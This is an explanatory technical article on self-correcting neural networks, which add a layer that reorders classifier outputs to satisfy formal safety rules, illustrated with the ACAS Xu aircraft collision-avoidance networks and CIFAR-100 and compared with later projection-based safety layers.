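# Self-correcting neural networks for safe classification

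## The problem and the language for stating what is safe

A self-correcting neural network (SC-Net) is an ordinary trained classifier with one extra layer, the SC-Layer, at its end. The layer checks the classifier's output against rules that people wrote beforehand, and rearranges the output if it breaks a rule. Klas Leino, Aymeric Fromherz, Ravi Mangal, Matt Fredrikson, Bryan Parno and Corina Păsăreanu introduced both the layer and a small formal language for writing the rules in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks for Safe Classification* (2022). They posted the first preprint on 23 July 2021, when they still called the networks "self-repairing". They posted a revised version under the present title on 10 June 2022, and presented the work that summer at FoMLAS, a workshop on formal methods for autonomous systems that rely on machine learning.

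A classifier assigns each input to one of $m$ classes. For an input $x$, the network computes a vector $y = f(x)$ of $m$ scores, called logits, one per class. The network's prediction, $F(x)$, is the class with the highest logit, called the top class. Sorting the classes from highest logit to lowest gives the class order. If a network with five classes produces the logits 2.1, 0.3, 1.9, −0.4 and 0.8, its top class is the first, and the class order is first, third, fifth, second, fourth. A safety rule may also concern lower positions in this order, although most users of a classifier look only at the top class.

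A network can be right almost all the time and still break a safety rule, because accuracy is an average over a sample of inputs, but the rule covers every input in some region, including ones nobody sampled. If the region is small or its inputs are rare, errors inside it hardly change the average.

A safety rule may constrain the classifier very little. For example, "Do not report that all is clear when another aircraft is dead ahead" excludes one answer but does not specify which way to turn or how hard. In a learned classifier, the training data determines those choices. The rule alone would not give an engineer a usable classifier, so Leino and colleagues keep the trained network and add the rules on top.

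### ACAS Xu, the running example

Much of the work on verifying neural networks uses ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, as a test case. Its designers computed scores for the possible manoeuvres in a very large number of discrete encounter situations and stored them in a table. Even after they thinned the table by a factor of 180, it held 600 million numbers and took up more than 2 GB, too much for certified avionics hardware. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, therefore trained neural networks to approximate the table.

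Seven quantities describe an encounter. Five are geometric: the distance and angle to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The other two are the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the system's previous advisory. Julian and colleagues found that one big network was about fifty times slower than the table, so they split the data by the last two quantities. Nine values of the time and five previous advisories make 45 combinations, each with its own small network. Each network takes the five geometric quantities as inputs and has five outputs, one score for each advisory: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.0.

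The compression worked by the usual measures. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final set of networks had a near mid-air collision probability of 1.451 × 10⁻⁴, slightly lower than the table's 1.472 × 10⁻⁴. But Julian and colleagues acknowledge that simulation cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every possible state.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues (2017) sought that guarantee with a solver that either finds an input on which a network breaks a given property or proves that no such input exists. They checked ten properties on a closely related set of 45 networks. One property was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching, and it held on all 42 networks where they tested it. The solver also found an input on which a network's output differed from the table it was supposed to reproduce. Katz and colleagues proposed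 retraining the network to fix such faults. Leino and colleagues instead enforce the property while the network runs, without changing the network itself.

In the networks that Katz and colleagues tested, the lowest score marks the best advisory. Leino and colleagues instead choose the advisory with the highest score, so their properties use "maximal" where the 2017 work uses "minimal".

### Safe-ordering constraints

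Definition 1 of the paper defines a safe-ordering constraint as a rule with a precondition $P$ and a postcondition $Q$. If $P$ holds for the input $x$, then $Q$ must hold for the logits $y = f(x)$.

The precondition can be any decidable proposition about the input, that is, any test that a program can always finish with a yes or a no. The postcondition is much more restricted. Its smallest piece is an order literal, $y_i < y_j$, which requires class $j$ to score higher than class $i$. Larger postconditions come from joining smaller ones with "and" or "or":

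$$Q \;::=\; y_i < y_j \;\mid\; Q \wedge Q \;\mid\; Q \vee Q$$

An engineer can specify a set of constraints. For a given input, a constraint applies only if its precondition holds, and the postconditions of all the constraints that apply together form the active postcondition. If no precondition holds, the network may order the classes in any way.

The grammar has no "not", but it can still express negation. The negation of $y_i < y_j$ is $y_i \geq y_j$. *Self-correcting neural networks for safe classification* assumes that no two logits are equal, so this is the same as $y_j < y_i$, which is also an order literal. The negation of a longer formula reduces to negated literals by the usual rules of logic: "not (A and B)" becomes "(not A) or (not B)", and "not (A or B)" becomes "(not A) and (not B)". Without the assumption, two logits could be equal, which would make both $y_i < y_j$ and $y_j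 < y_i$ false, so swapping the classes would no longer negate the literal.

Two of the ACAS Xu properties show the connectives at work. In the first, the intruder is directly ahead and coming closer, and the system must not advise clear of conflict. Katz and colleagues give the precondition in numbers, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second:

$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad -0.06 \le \theta \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960$$

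Here $\rho$ is the distance, $\theta$ the angle to the intruder and $\psi$ the intruder's heading relative to one's own. A heading close to $\pi$ means that the two aircraft are flying towards each other, and at these speeds they would close the horizontal gap in under a second. Clear of conflict (COC) fails to be the top class exactly when at least one other advisory beats it, so the postcondition is a chain of "or":

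$$y_{\text{COC}} < y_{\text{WL}} \;\vee\; y_{\text{COC}} < y_{\text{WR}} \;\vee\; y_{\text{COC}} < y_{\text{SL}} \;\vee\; y_{\text{COC}} < y_{\text{SR}}$$

Any one of the four disjuncts is enough. The rule does not care which turn wins.

The second rule concerns an intruder that is near and approaching from the left: between 250 and 400 feet away, at an angle of 0.2 to 0.4 radians, flying almost exactly the opposite way, with neither aircraft faster than 400 feet per second and one's own no slower than 100. The system must then advise strong right (SR). To be the top class, strong right has to beat every other advisory, so "and" takes the place of "or":

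$$y_{\text{COC}} < y_{\text{SR}} \;\wedge\; y_{\text{WL}} < y_{\text{SR}} \;\wedge\; y_{\text{WR}} < y_{\text{SR}} \;\wedge\; y_{\text{SL}} < y_{\text{SR}}$$

Five advisories can stand in 120 different orders. Under the clear-of-conflict rule 96 of them remain permissible, and under the strong-right rule only 24.

### What the language can express

The language can express nine of the ten ACAS Xu properties. The table restates them, taking the highest score as the advice, and its last column is derived by counting.

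| Property | Situation | Requirement | Postcondition | Orders allowed (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Clear-of-conflict score stays within a fixed bound | Not expressible | – |
| 2 | The same | Clear of conflict is not the worst advisory | "Or" of 4 literals | 96 |
| 3 | Intruder directly ahead, approaching | Clear of conflict is not the advice | "Or" of 4 | 96 |
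| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, moving away more slowly than one's own aircraft | Clear of conflict is not the advice | "Or" of 4 | 96 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | "And" of 4 | 24 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | Clear of conflict | "And" of 4 | 24 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | "And" of two "or" groups | 72 |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, last advisory weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left | "Or" of two "and" groups | 48 |
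| 9 | Intruder nearby, last advisory weak right | Strong left | "And" of 4 | 24 |
| 10 | Intruder far away, in a different region from property 6 | Clear of conflict | "And" of 4 | 24 |

Not every property applies to all 45 networks. Katz and colleagues tested properties 5 to 10 on one network each, because each property applies to a particular previous advisory and a particular time to loss of vertical separation. An engineer who wanted to enforce these properties would have to attach different sets of rules to different networks.

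Not every written rule should be enforced. Katz and colleagues checked property 2 on 36 networks, and the solver found violations on 35 of them. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their last advisory, even when the intruder is far off, and Katz and colleagues later decided that this behaviour was acceptable. A correction layer given property 2 would override behaviour that the people who proposed the property had accepted.

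The language also covers local robustness, the requirement that small changes to an input should not change the prediction. Take a fixed input $x_0$ whose top class is $c$, and a radius $\delta$. The precondition is that $x$ lies within $\delta$ of $x_0$, and the postcondition is that $c$ outranks every other class:

$$\lVert x - x_0 \rVert \le \delta \;\Longrightarrow\; \bigwedge_{j \ne c} y_j < y_c$$

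Networks do fail this requirement. Katz and colleagues tested five points on an ACAS Xu network, and around one of them the solver found an input within 0.05 whose top class differed from the point's, and proved that there was none within 0.025. The encoding works because $x_0$ and $c$ are constants that the engineer knows when writing the rule. It protects only inputs near the chosen points. If the engineer chooses two points with different top classes and their neighbourhoods overlap, an input in the overlap activates both rules, and no order of the classes can satisfy both.

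A rule for CIFAR-100 puts the language to a different use. CIFAR-100 is a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes, which its makers grouped into 20 superclasses of five. Maple, oak, palm, pine and willow form one superclass, for example. The rule says that if the top class belongs to a superclass $C$, then all five classes of $C$ must outrank the other 95:

$$F(x) \in C \;\Longrightarrow\; \bigwedge_{i \in C,\; j \notin C} y_j < y_i$$

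Each of the five classes in a superclass must score higher than each of the other 95 classes, so one superclass needs 5 × 95 = 475 order literals. The ACAS Xu properties need between four and eight.

The precondition here tests the network's own prediction, while those for ACAS Xu test distances and speeds. Definition 1 allows this because a program can compute $F(x)$ from $x$, but the rule then requires only that the output be consistent with the network's own prediction. Suppose the network classifies a photograph of a maple as a bus. Bus shares a superclass with bicycle, motorcycle, pickup truck and train, so the rule requires all of these to rank above maple. The output becomes more coherent, but the correct answer may move further down the list.

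### What the language leaves out

Property 1 is the only ACAS Xu property that order literals cannot express. It requires the score for clear of conflict to be at most 1500 on the scale of the original networks, but order literals only compare scores with each other. Adding the same large constant to all five scores can push the score for clear of conflict past any limit without changing the truth value of any order literal. The language also cannot require one class's score to exceed another's by a given margin, because the margin can change while the order stays the same.

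Safe-ordering constraints also cannot relate the outputs for two arbitrary inputs, because each constraint applies to one input and one vector of logits. Katz and colleagues define a global form of robustness that needs such a relation, which requires that for any two inputs within $\delta$ of each other, each output differ by at most $\epsilon$. A common fairness requirement, that two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute should get the same decision, also relates two outputs. An engineer can state such a requirement around a fixed $x_0$, as with local robustness, but not for all pairs of inputs.

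The argument for specifying the order of a classifier's outputs rather than their values is that people usually act on the top class, and sometimes on the ranking, while the size of a logit has no settled meaning of its own. Values can also be nearly right while the decision is wrong. When Julian and colleagues trained a network on the ordinary squared error, it approximated the table's scores accurately but reproduced its turning advisories only 72 to 74 per cent of the time, because the best and second-best scores are often close. A loss function that penalised errors in the harmful direction more heavily raised this to between 90 and 94 per cent.

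In ACAS Xu, though, the values still matter. The sensors are imperfect, so the system evaluates a weighted set of possible states and advises the manoeuvre with the best weighted sum of scores. If an "and" of order literals holds in every possible state, it also holds for the sum. For example, if strong right beats every other advisory in each state, it also beats them in the sum. An "or" of order literals can hold in every state and still fail for the sum. Suppose two states are equally likely. Clear of conflict scores 9 in both, strong left scores 10 in the first and 0 in the second, strong right scores 0 in the first and 10 in the second, and the weak turns score 0 in both. Clear of conflict is not the top class in either state, so both outputs obey the clear-of-conflict rule. But it averages 9, against 5 for each strong turn, so the system advises it.

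## How the correction layer changes an unsafe output

The SC-Layer receives the logits $y = f(x)$ and the input $x$, which it needs to test the preconditions. It returns either a vector of logits that obeys the active postcondition or ⊥ to abstain. *Self-Repairing Neural Networks* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021), the first preprint of the work, describes the three procedures that make up the layer, and the 2022 version keeps them under slightly different names. Algorithm 3.1 determines whether to intervene, Algorithm 3.2 selects which order literals to enforce, and Algorithm 3.3 rearranges the logits to satisfy them.

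### Choosing what to enforce

Algorithm 3.1 first tests every constraint on $x$ and $y$. If they all hold, it returns $y$ unchanged. Otherwise, Algorithm 3.2 collects the active postcondition for $x$.

The correction layer then expands the active postcondition into disjuncts joined by "or", each containing only order literals joined by "and". For example, ACAS Xu property 7 forbids both strong left and strong right turns. One group of four literals requires at least one other advisory to beat strong left, and a second group does the same for strong right. Choosing one literal from each group gives 4 × 4 = 16 disjuncts. One of them is impossible because it requires strong left and strong right to beat each other.

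The layer finds such contradictions by building an ordering graph for each disjunct, in which an arrow from one class to another means that the first must score higher. A disjunct can be satisfied if and only if its graph has no cycle, because a cycle would require a class to score higher than itself. In the impossible disjunct of property 7, the two arrows between the strong turns form a cycle, so the layer rejects that disjunct.

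Any disjunct without a cycle would make the output safe, but some would change the prediction needlessly. A class can come first only if it is a root, since an arrow pointing to it means that some other class must beat it. The layer therefore goes through the list twice, trying only the disjuncts in which the network's top class is a root on the first pass and the rest on the second. It generates each disjunct only when it needs it, which saves memory. It stops at the first disjunct without a cycle. If every disjunct has a cycle, it abstains.

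### Rearranging the logits

Algorithm 3.3 puts the classes in an order that respects every arrow of the chosen graph (a topological sort). It also sorts the original logit values from highest to lowest. The first class in the new order receives the highest value, the second class the second highest, and so on:

$$y'_j = y^{s}_{\pi(j)}$$

Here $y^s$ is the sorted list of values and $\pi(j)$ is the position of class $j$ in the new order, counting from 0. The corrected vector contains the same numbers as the original but assigns them to different classes.

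A graph with few arrows allows many orders. For transparency, Algorithm 3.3 needs only a sort that puts the original top class first whenever that class is a root. Algorithm B.1, in the appendix of the 2022 version, gives one such sort. Leino and colleagues adapted it from a parallel method of 1981 that looked only at the graph and ignored the original ranking. Their version computes two numbers for each class $j$:

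$$v_j = \min\{\,y_i : i = j \text{ or } i \text{ is an ancestor of } j\,\}, \qquad d_j = \text{length of the longest path ending at } j$$

An ancestor of $j$ is any class from which a chain of arrows leads to $j$. The algorithm sorts the classes by $v$, highest first, and breaks ties by putting the class with the smaller depth $d$ first.

This order always places a class after its ancestors. A class's ancestors include all the ancestors of its ancestors, so its $v$ is never higher than theirs. If a class and its ancestor have equal values, the class goes second because it has the greater depth. A root has no ancestors, so its $v$ is its own logit, and a root that already had the highest logit stays first.

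The paper's worked example uses property 2 of ACAS Xu, under which clear of conflict must not be the lowest-scoring advisory. The network's logits are $y = [100, 900, 300, 140, 500]$, with the classes numbered from 0 as in the table. Clear of conflict is lowest, so the output breaks the rule. Suppose that Algorithm 3.2 returns the disjunct $y_0 > y_2$, which requires clear of conflict to beat weak right. The graph then has a single arrow, from class 0 to class 2, and Algorithm B.1 gives:

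| Class | Original logit | $v$ | $d$ | New position | New logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, clear of conflict | 100 | 100 | 0 | 4th | 140 |
| 1, weak left | 900 | 900 | 0 | 1st | 900 |
| 2, weak right | 300 | 100 | 1 | 5th | 100 |
| 3, strong left | 140 | 140 | 0 | 3rd | 300 |
| 4, strong right | 500 | 500 | 0 | 2nd | 500 |

The corrected vector is $[140, 900, 100, 300, 500]$. Leino and colleagues print $[300, 900, 140, 100, 500]$ instead, describing it as one possible result of the sorting step. Both vectors satisfy the rule and keep weak left on top. The printed version moves clear of conflict above weak right, while Algorithm B.1 moves weak right below clear of conflict.

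The pseudocode omits a conversion that an implementation must include. Its last line calls argsort, a standard function that lists the classes in their new order, here 1, 4, 3, 0, 2. Algorithm 3.3 needs the position of each class in that order, which is 3, 0, 4, 2, 1 for classes 0 to 4. The paper's trace of Algorithm B.1 includes this conversion.

### One matrix for the sort and the cycle test

Both the sort and the cycle test need to know which classes can reach which others along the arrows. Leino and colleagues compute this once, in a matrix $P$ whose entry $P_{ij}$ is the length of the longest path from class $i$ to class $j$. The starting matrix has 1 wherever an arrow runs from $i$ to $j$, 0 on the rest of the diagonal, and $-\infty$ everywhere else. The algorithm then squares the matrix repeatedly, with addition in place of multiplication and the maximum in place of addition:

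$$(PP)_{ij} = \max_k\,(P_{ik} + P_{kj})$$

Each squaring doubles the length of the paths that the matrix covers. Five classes need three squarings, and 100 classes need seven.

In column $j$ of the finished matrix, the entries that are not $-\infty$ mark class $j$ and its ancestors, which gives $v_j$. The largest entry in the column is the depth $d_j$. A disjunct is impossible exactly when its constraints form a cycle, which makes the sum of the matrix's diagonal positive. Without a cycle, every diagonal entry is 0. For example, if class 0 must beat class 1 and class 1 must beat class 0, the first squaring already makes $P_{00} = 1 + 1 = 2$.

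A general-purpose SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values can satisfy a logical formula about numbers, could also find a permitted order. Leino and colleagues instead built their own procedure from the array operations that machine-learning libraries provide, so that it can run on a graphics processor together with the network and the library can differentiate through it during training. An external solver offers neither advantage. The layer also does not need a solver's generality, because the cycle test is enough to decide whether a disjunct made of order literals can be satisfied.

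### Whether the change is minimal

Leino and colleagues write in their overview that the layer "minimally permutes" the output while preserving the top class where it can. One natural way to measure a permutation is to count the pairs of classes whose relative order it reverses. The counts and examples that follow come from applying the paper's published algorithms and do not appear in the paper.

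In the worked example, the original order of the classes is 1, 4, 2, 3, 0. The printed result reverses two pairs, because clear of conflict overtakes both weak right and strong left. The result of Algorithm B.1 also reverses two, because weak right falls behind both strong left and clear of conflict. No order that satisfies $y_0 > y_2$ can reverse fewer, since strong left originally stands between those two classes. But the disjunct $y_0 > y_3$ would also satisfy the rule. It gives $[140, 900, 300, 100, 500]$, which reverses only one pair and is closer to the original logits, at a Euclidean distance of about 57 instead of 259. Weak left is a root in both disjuncts, so the layer gives them equal priority and takes whichever comes first in the list. The layer therefore does not always choose the disjunct that changes the output least.

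Here the choice affects only the lower ranks, but under other rules it can determine the advice. Property 8 allows either clear of conflict or weak left to rank first. Suppose the network scores strong right at 10, weak left at 9, weak right at 3, strong left at 2 and clear of conflict at 1. Strong right is not a root in either disjunct, so the layer uses the first disjunct in the list. If the engineer listed clear of conflict first, the SC-Net advises clear of conflict, which the network scored lowest, even though weak left, which it scored second highest, was also permitted. An engineer who uses such a rule should list the preferred alternative first or change the layer to compare the scores.

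The rule against advising "clear of conflict" does not have this problem. Whichever of the rule's four disjuncts the layer uses, Algorithm B.1 moves "clear of conflict" below the advisory named in that disjunct and keeps the other four advisories in their original order. The network's second choice therefore always becomes the advice.

The sort can also change the order more than necessary when there is only one disjunct. Suppose that strong right must come first, but the network ranks the classes strong left, weak right, weak left, clear of conflict, strong right. Strong right is an ancestor of the other four, so all five classes get its low score as their $v$. The other four also share depth 1, so they tie, and the pseudocode does not specify how to break the tie. If the sorting routine breaks it by class number, the new order is the old one backwards, with all ten pairs reversed. Moving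 only strong right to the front would have reversed four.

The superclass rule for CIFAR-100 produces the same kind of tie. If the lowest-ranked member of the favoured superclass ranks 60th, 55 classes from outside the superclass rank above it. The correction makes these 55 tie, which erases the network's ranking among them. Adding the original logit as a third sorting criterion would restore that ranking. The extra criterion cannot violate an ordering required by an arrow, because classes with the same $v$ and the same depth are never ancestors of one another.

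Breaking ties this way would still not correct the choice of disjunct. A Max-SMT solver, which satisfies as many optional requirements as possible, could search for the order with the fewest reversed pairs, but using one would lose the advantages of the built-in procedure.

### Training through the layer

An engineer can attach the SC-Layer to a trained network or train the network with the layer in place. Leino and colleagues made the layer differentiable so that networks could be trained with it, hoping this would produce networks that are more often both safe and correct.

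Each corrected logit is a copy of one original logit, so its derivative is 1 with respect to that logit and 0 with respect to all the others. During backpropagation, the gradient of each corrected logit passes unchanged to the original it was copied from. A small change in the logits usually leaves their order the same, so the derivative of the choice of order is zero wherever it exists. The gradient therefore contains no information about how a different order would have changed the loss.

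Training through the correction layer can improve the corrected output while moving the underlying network further from the safety rule. Suppose the rule requires "strong right" to score higher than "clear of conflict", but the network scores "strong right" at 6 and "clear of conflict" at 9. The layer swaps the two values, so the corrected logit for "strong right" is a copy of the network's score for "clear of conflict". If "strong right" is also the correct label, the usual classification loss falls as its corrected logit rises. A step of gradient descent therefore raises the network's score for "clear of conflict" and lowers its score for "strong right".

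Leino and colleagues found that plain training with the layer had no clear advantage over adding it after training. One possible reason is misdirected gradients of this kind. Another is that the layer does not change the gradient at any training example where the network's output already satisfies the rules.

### Layers that project the output instead

Several later safety layers change the output values themselves, moving them to a nearby point in the permitted set, and their designers train them together with the network. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, enforce affine rules, which have the form $a \cdot y \le b$ with coefficients that may depend on the input. An order literal $y_i < y_j$ fits this form almost exactly, as $y_i - y_j \le 0$. For a single rule, the nearest permitted point is

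$$\mathcal{P}(y) = y - \frac{a}{\lVert a \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\; a \cdot y - b)$$

For the scores of 9 and 6 above, the formula gives 7.5 for both classes. The projection stops at the boundary of the permitted set, where the two scores in an order literal are tied, so an engineer would have to add a small margin to the rule. The SC-Layer avoids the tie by swapping the values.

Projection also interferes with gradients. Min and Azizan show that their layer removes the part of the gradient that points along the coefficient vectors of the violated rules. If the whole gradient lies in those directions, training receives no signal from that example. This happens in the two-class case, where the SC-Layer would instead reverse the signal. Min and Azizan consider such cases rare in practice because other examples in the same batch usually supply a gradient. In a small test, training on a single data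 point stalled at a learning rate of 0.01 but reached the target once they added a second point or raised the rate to 0.1. They also suggest leaving the layer out for the first few rounds of training and penalising violations instead.

When there are several rules, HardNet's formula works only if their coefficient vectors are linearly independent, so the network cannot have more rules than outputs. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit. Its layer forms combinations of the rules and projects the output onto the boundary of each combination. It discards any resulting point that breaks a rule and keeps the remaining one nearest to the original output. Where a boundary contains more than one point, a second trained network chooses which to use.

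Zhao and colleagues also report that a simulated wheeled robot passed three obstacles and arrived near its goal when its network was trained with the projection layer. When they instead added the projection to a network trained without it, the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never arrived.

A larger comparison gave more mixed results. Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, keep a drone's acceleration commands inside an ellipsoid of safe values. Their layer approximates the nearest safe command in a fixed number of steps, each designed to end inside the ellipsoid. They trained networks to imitate an expert controller and flew them through simulated narrow mazes, with 108 flights for each condition. The layer was active during all the flights counted here, and no drone hit a wall.

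| Training examples | Reached the goal, trained with the layer | Reached the goal, layer added afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102 | 60 |
| 20,000 | 90 | 102 |
| Full set, about 83,000 | 96 | 102 |

Training with the layer helped a great deal when data were scarce and hurt slightly when they were not. The null result of Leino and colleagues is therefore not surprising, though steering a drone is a different task from classification. Findeisen and colleagues also guarded against vanishing gradients by adding a second term to the loss, with a weight of 0.1. This term compares the network's proposal, before the layer changes it, with the expert's command. A similar term on the original logits of an SC-Net would counteract the reversed gradient in the two-class example only if its weight were large enough.

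The projection layers and the SC-Layer also differ in the rules they can take. Projection works best on a convex set, which contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Order literals joined by "and" always define a convex set, because each literal restricts the logits to one side of a plane. The set is generally not convex when literals are joined by "or". In the earlier example of two equally likely aircraft states, the point halfway between two permitted score vectors breaks the rule.

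The safety constraint in Zhao and colleagues' robot experiment contained an "or", since a robot is clear of an obstacle if it is beyond at least one of the obstacle's edges. They replaced the "or" with a single smooth, slightly stricter rule that also forbids some safe positions close to the obstacle. The SC-Layer doesn't need this approximation because it splits the "or" into disjuncts, each of which defines a convex set, and enforces one of them. A designer could combine the two approaches by projecting onto the set for each disjunct and keeping the nearest result, which would minimize the distance between the original and corrected outputs.

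Large "and" rules are also easier for the SC-Layer, because it only handles the order of the outputs. It represents the superclass rule for CIFAR-100, which has 475 literals, as a single graph. The same rule is too large for HardNet's closed formula. CAffNet accepts any number of rules in principle, but even its reduced version would have to consider more than $10^{100}$ combinations of rules. Min and Azizan describe a variant of HardNet that could enforce the superclass rule, but it has to solve an optimisation problem for every input.

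## What the theorems guarantee and what they leave out

Leino and colleagues set out what a correction layer must achieve before they describe one. Definition 2 of *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* has two conditions. Let $\Phi$ be the set of rules, let $\Phi(x,y)$ mean that the logits $y$ obey every rule that applies to the input $x$, and let $f^{\Phi}$ be the SC-Net built from the network $f$. For every input $x$:

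$$\text{Safety:}\quad (\exists y.\ \Phi(x,y)) \;\Longrightarrow\; \Phi(x, f^{\Phi}(x))$$

$$\text{Forewarning:}\quad f^{\Phi}(x) = \bot \;\Longleftrightarrow\; \forall y.\ \neg\Phi(x,y)$$

The first condition requires a safe output wherever one exists. A layer that always abstained would meet this condition, because the definition counts abstention (⊥) as obeying every rule. Forewarning excludes that layer by allowing abstention only where no vector of logits could obey the rules.

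Theorem 5 is that the SC-Layer meets both conditions, forewarning and safety, and its proof follows the steps of the algorithm. Expanding the active postcondition into disjuncts does not change its meaning, so an output obeys the rules exactly when it satisfies at least one disjunct. A disjunct's ordering graph has a cycle exactly when no output can satisfy that disjunct. The layer abstains only after finding a cycle in every disjunct, which gives forewarning. For safety, each literal $y_i < y_j$ in the disjunct that the layer chose adds an arrow from $j$ to $i$ in the ordering graph, so the sort places $j$ before $i$. The layer assigns values in that order from highest to lowest, so $j$ receives the higher value and the literal holds.

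This argument does not depend on how the network computed its logits, so Leino and colleagues can claim safety for all values of the network's weights. Neither retraining nor an adversarial input can make an SC-Net break a rule. By contrast, a solver's proof about an ordinary network covers only the weights the solver examined. But even an SC-Net with random weights obeys every rule, so obeying the rules is not evidence that a network classifies well.

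The proof requires the logits to be distinct. If every weight and bias in the last layer is zero, all the logits are equal, and no rearrangement can put one strictly above another. Leino and colleagues suggest perturbing tied logits slightly, and the claim about all weights holds only with that step.

The theorem covers the algorithm, so its guarantee applies to a program only if the program implements the algorithm correctly. In the worked example with logits $[100, 900, 300, 140, 500]$, a programmer who left out the conversion from class order to positions would get $[500, 100, 140, 900, 300]$. This output happens to satisfy the rule, but it moves weak left from first place to last and makes strong left the advice.

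### Rules that clash

Rules can conflict at a single point. Leino and colleagues give an example with one numerical input, $x$. If $x \le 0.5$, class 1 must rank above class 0, and if $x \ge 0.5$, class 0 must rank above class 1. Both rules apply only at 0.5, so the SC-Net abstains there. It must give an answer at every other input. Making either inequality strict would remove the conflict.

Abstention is of little use to an aircraft in flight. Leino and colleagues reject monitors that detect a violation and abort the computation, because an unmanned system has to keep operating in real time. An SC-Net that returns ⊥ also leaves the aircraft without an advisory, so the designer has to make sure beforehand that the rules never conflict, or provide a fallback.

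This check does not involve the network, so it remains valid after retraining. The designer looks for groups of rules whose preconditions can all hold at once and tests whether some ordering of the outputs satisfies all their postconditions. Many groups can be ruled out immediately. For example, ACAS Xu property 3 applies at distances of 1500 to 1800 feet and property 5 at 250 to 400 feet, so they never apply together. Checking the rules in pairs is not enough, because any two of the requirements $y_0 < y_1$, $y_1 < y_2$ and $y_2 < y_0$ are compatible, but all three form a cycle that no ordering can satisfy.

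### What happens to a correct prediction

Safety and forewarning would allow the layer to replace a good prediction with any other permitted one. Transparency limits this. Let $F(x)$ be the original network's top class and $F^{\Phi}(x)$ the SC-Net's. Then:

$$\big(\exists y.\ \Phi(x,y) \wedge \operatorname{argmax}_i\{y_i\} = F(x)\big) \;\Longrightarrow\; F^{\Phi}(x) = F(x)$$

By Theorem 6, the SC-Layer ensures that the SC-Net keeps the network's choice if at least one permitted order puts that choice first. The proof relies on the two-pass search and the sort, which together make the layer give up the network's choice only when every disjunct that would allow it contains a cycle.

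Theorem 2, accuracy preservation, follows from transparency. Leino and colleagues assume that the rules always permit the correct class, as given by an oracle $F^O$, to come first. If the network's top class for $x$ is correct, some permitted order puts that class first, so transparency keeps it. The correction therefore never turns a right answer into a wrong one, whatever the distribution of the inputs, and it may fix a wrong answer if the rules forbid the network's mistake.

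The proof assumes that the rules allow the correct class. If a rule forbids that class at some input, the layer still enforces the rule and the SC-Net gets that input wrong. The proof applies the assumption to each input separately, so a bad rule lowers accuracy only on inputs where it excludes the correct class.

A network can be accurate and unsafe on the same input, as in the worked example above. Suppose weak left is the correct advisory. The network is then accurate, because it scores weak left highest, at 900. But it scores clear of conflict lowest, which violates property 2. A weaker definition of transparency that protected only outputs that were already safe would not cover this input. The actual definition does, because some orders with weak left on top satisfy property 2. The SC-Net must therefore reorder the lower-ranked advisories and keep weak left on top.

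Transparency does not preserve those lower ranks, and under the CIFAR-100 rule this affects top-five accuracy, a common measure of how often the correct class is among the five highest-scoring ones. The rule puts all five members of the predicted superclass above the other 95 classes, so they become the corrected top five. The correct class is among them exactly when the network predicted the right superclass, which makes top-five accuracy the share of images whose superclass is predicted correctly. Leino and colleagues do not state this consequence, but it follows from their rule and from transparency.

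Correction can raise or lower top-five accuracy. In the earlier example of a maple labelled as a bus, suppose the network ranks maple second. The original output counts as correct by the top-five measure, but the corrected one does not. If the network instead predicts oak and ranks maple twentieth, the correction brings maple into the top five. Theorem 2 allows both cases because the top class stays the same.

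### Scores averaged over possible states

Leino and colleagues justify rules about the whole order partly by noting that ACAS Xu averages its scores over the possible states. But the theorems guarantee the order only within each state. The earlier example with two strong turns showed that an "or" rule can hold in every state and still fail for the average.

A rule joined only by "and" is safe from this failure if it applies in every possible state, but it can fail if it applies in only some of them. For an example not in the paper, suppose there are two equally likely states. In the first, strong right must beat clear of conflict, and does so by 6 to 5. In the second, the intruder is just outside the rule's range, and clear of conflict wins by 9 to 0. Clear of conflict then has the higher average score, 7 to 3. A rule applies in only some of the possible states whenever uncertainty about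 the intruder's position puts those states on both sides of a precondition's boundary. A designer could apply the layer to the averaged scores instead, but would then have to decide which of the possible states to test the preconditions on.

The paper's other averaging example works better. A program averages the logits of several images, considers only classes that appeared in the top five for at least one image, and picks the one with the highest average. The chosen class must share a superclass with the top class of at least one image. Under the CIFAR-100 rule, each image's top five classes make up one superclass, so every candidate already meets this requirement.

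### Obeying the rules and avoiding collisions

The theorems concern a single pass through the network. In flight, each advisory changes the aircraft's path and so changes the next input. Researchers call an analysis of one pass "open-loop" and an analysis of the whole cycle "closed-loop". *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analyses the 45 ACAS Xu networks in closed loop, under assumptions that favour the system: perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed.

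Bak and Tran's method works backwards from near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have lost vertical separation. For each such state, the program computes where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and checks whether the networks would have issued the advisory that led there. It repeats this step until no earlier state is possible or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range. In the second case, the system has failed to prevent a collision even though it was active from the moment the aircraft came into range. To keep the number of cases finite, Bak and Tran round the state to a grid before running the networks, then replay any collision they find without rounding.

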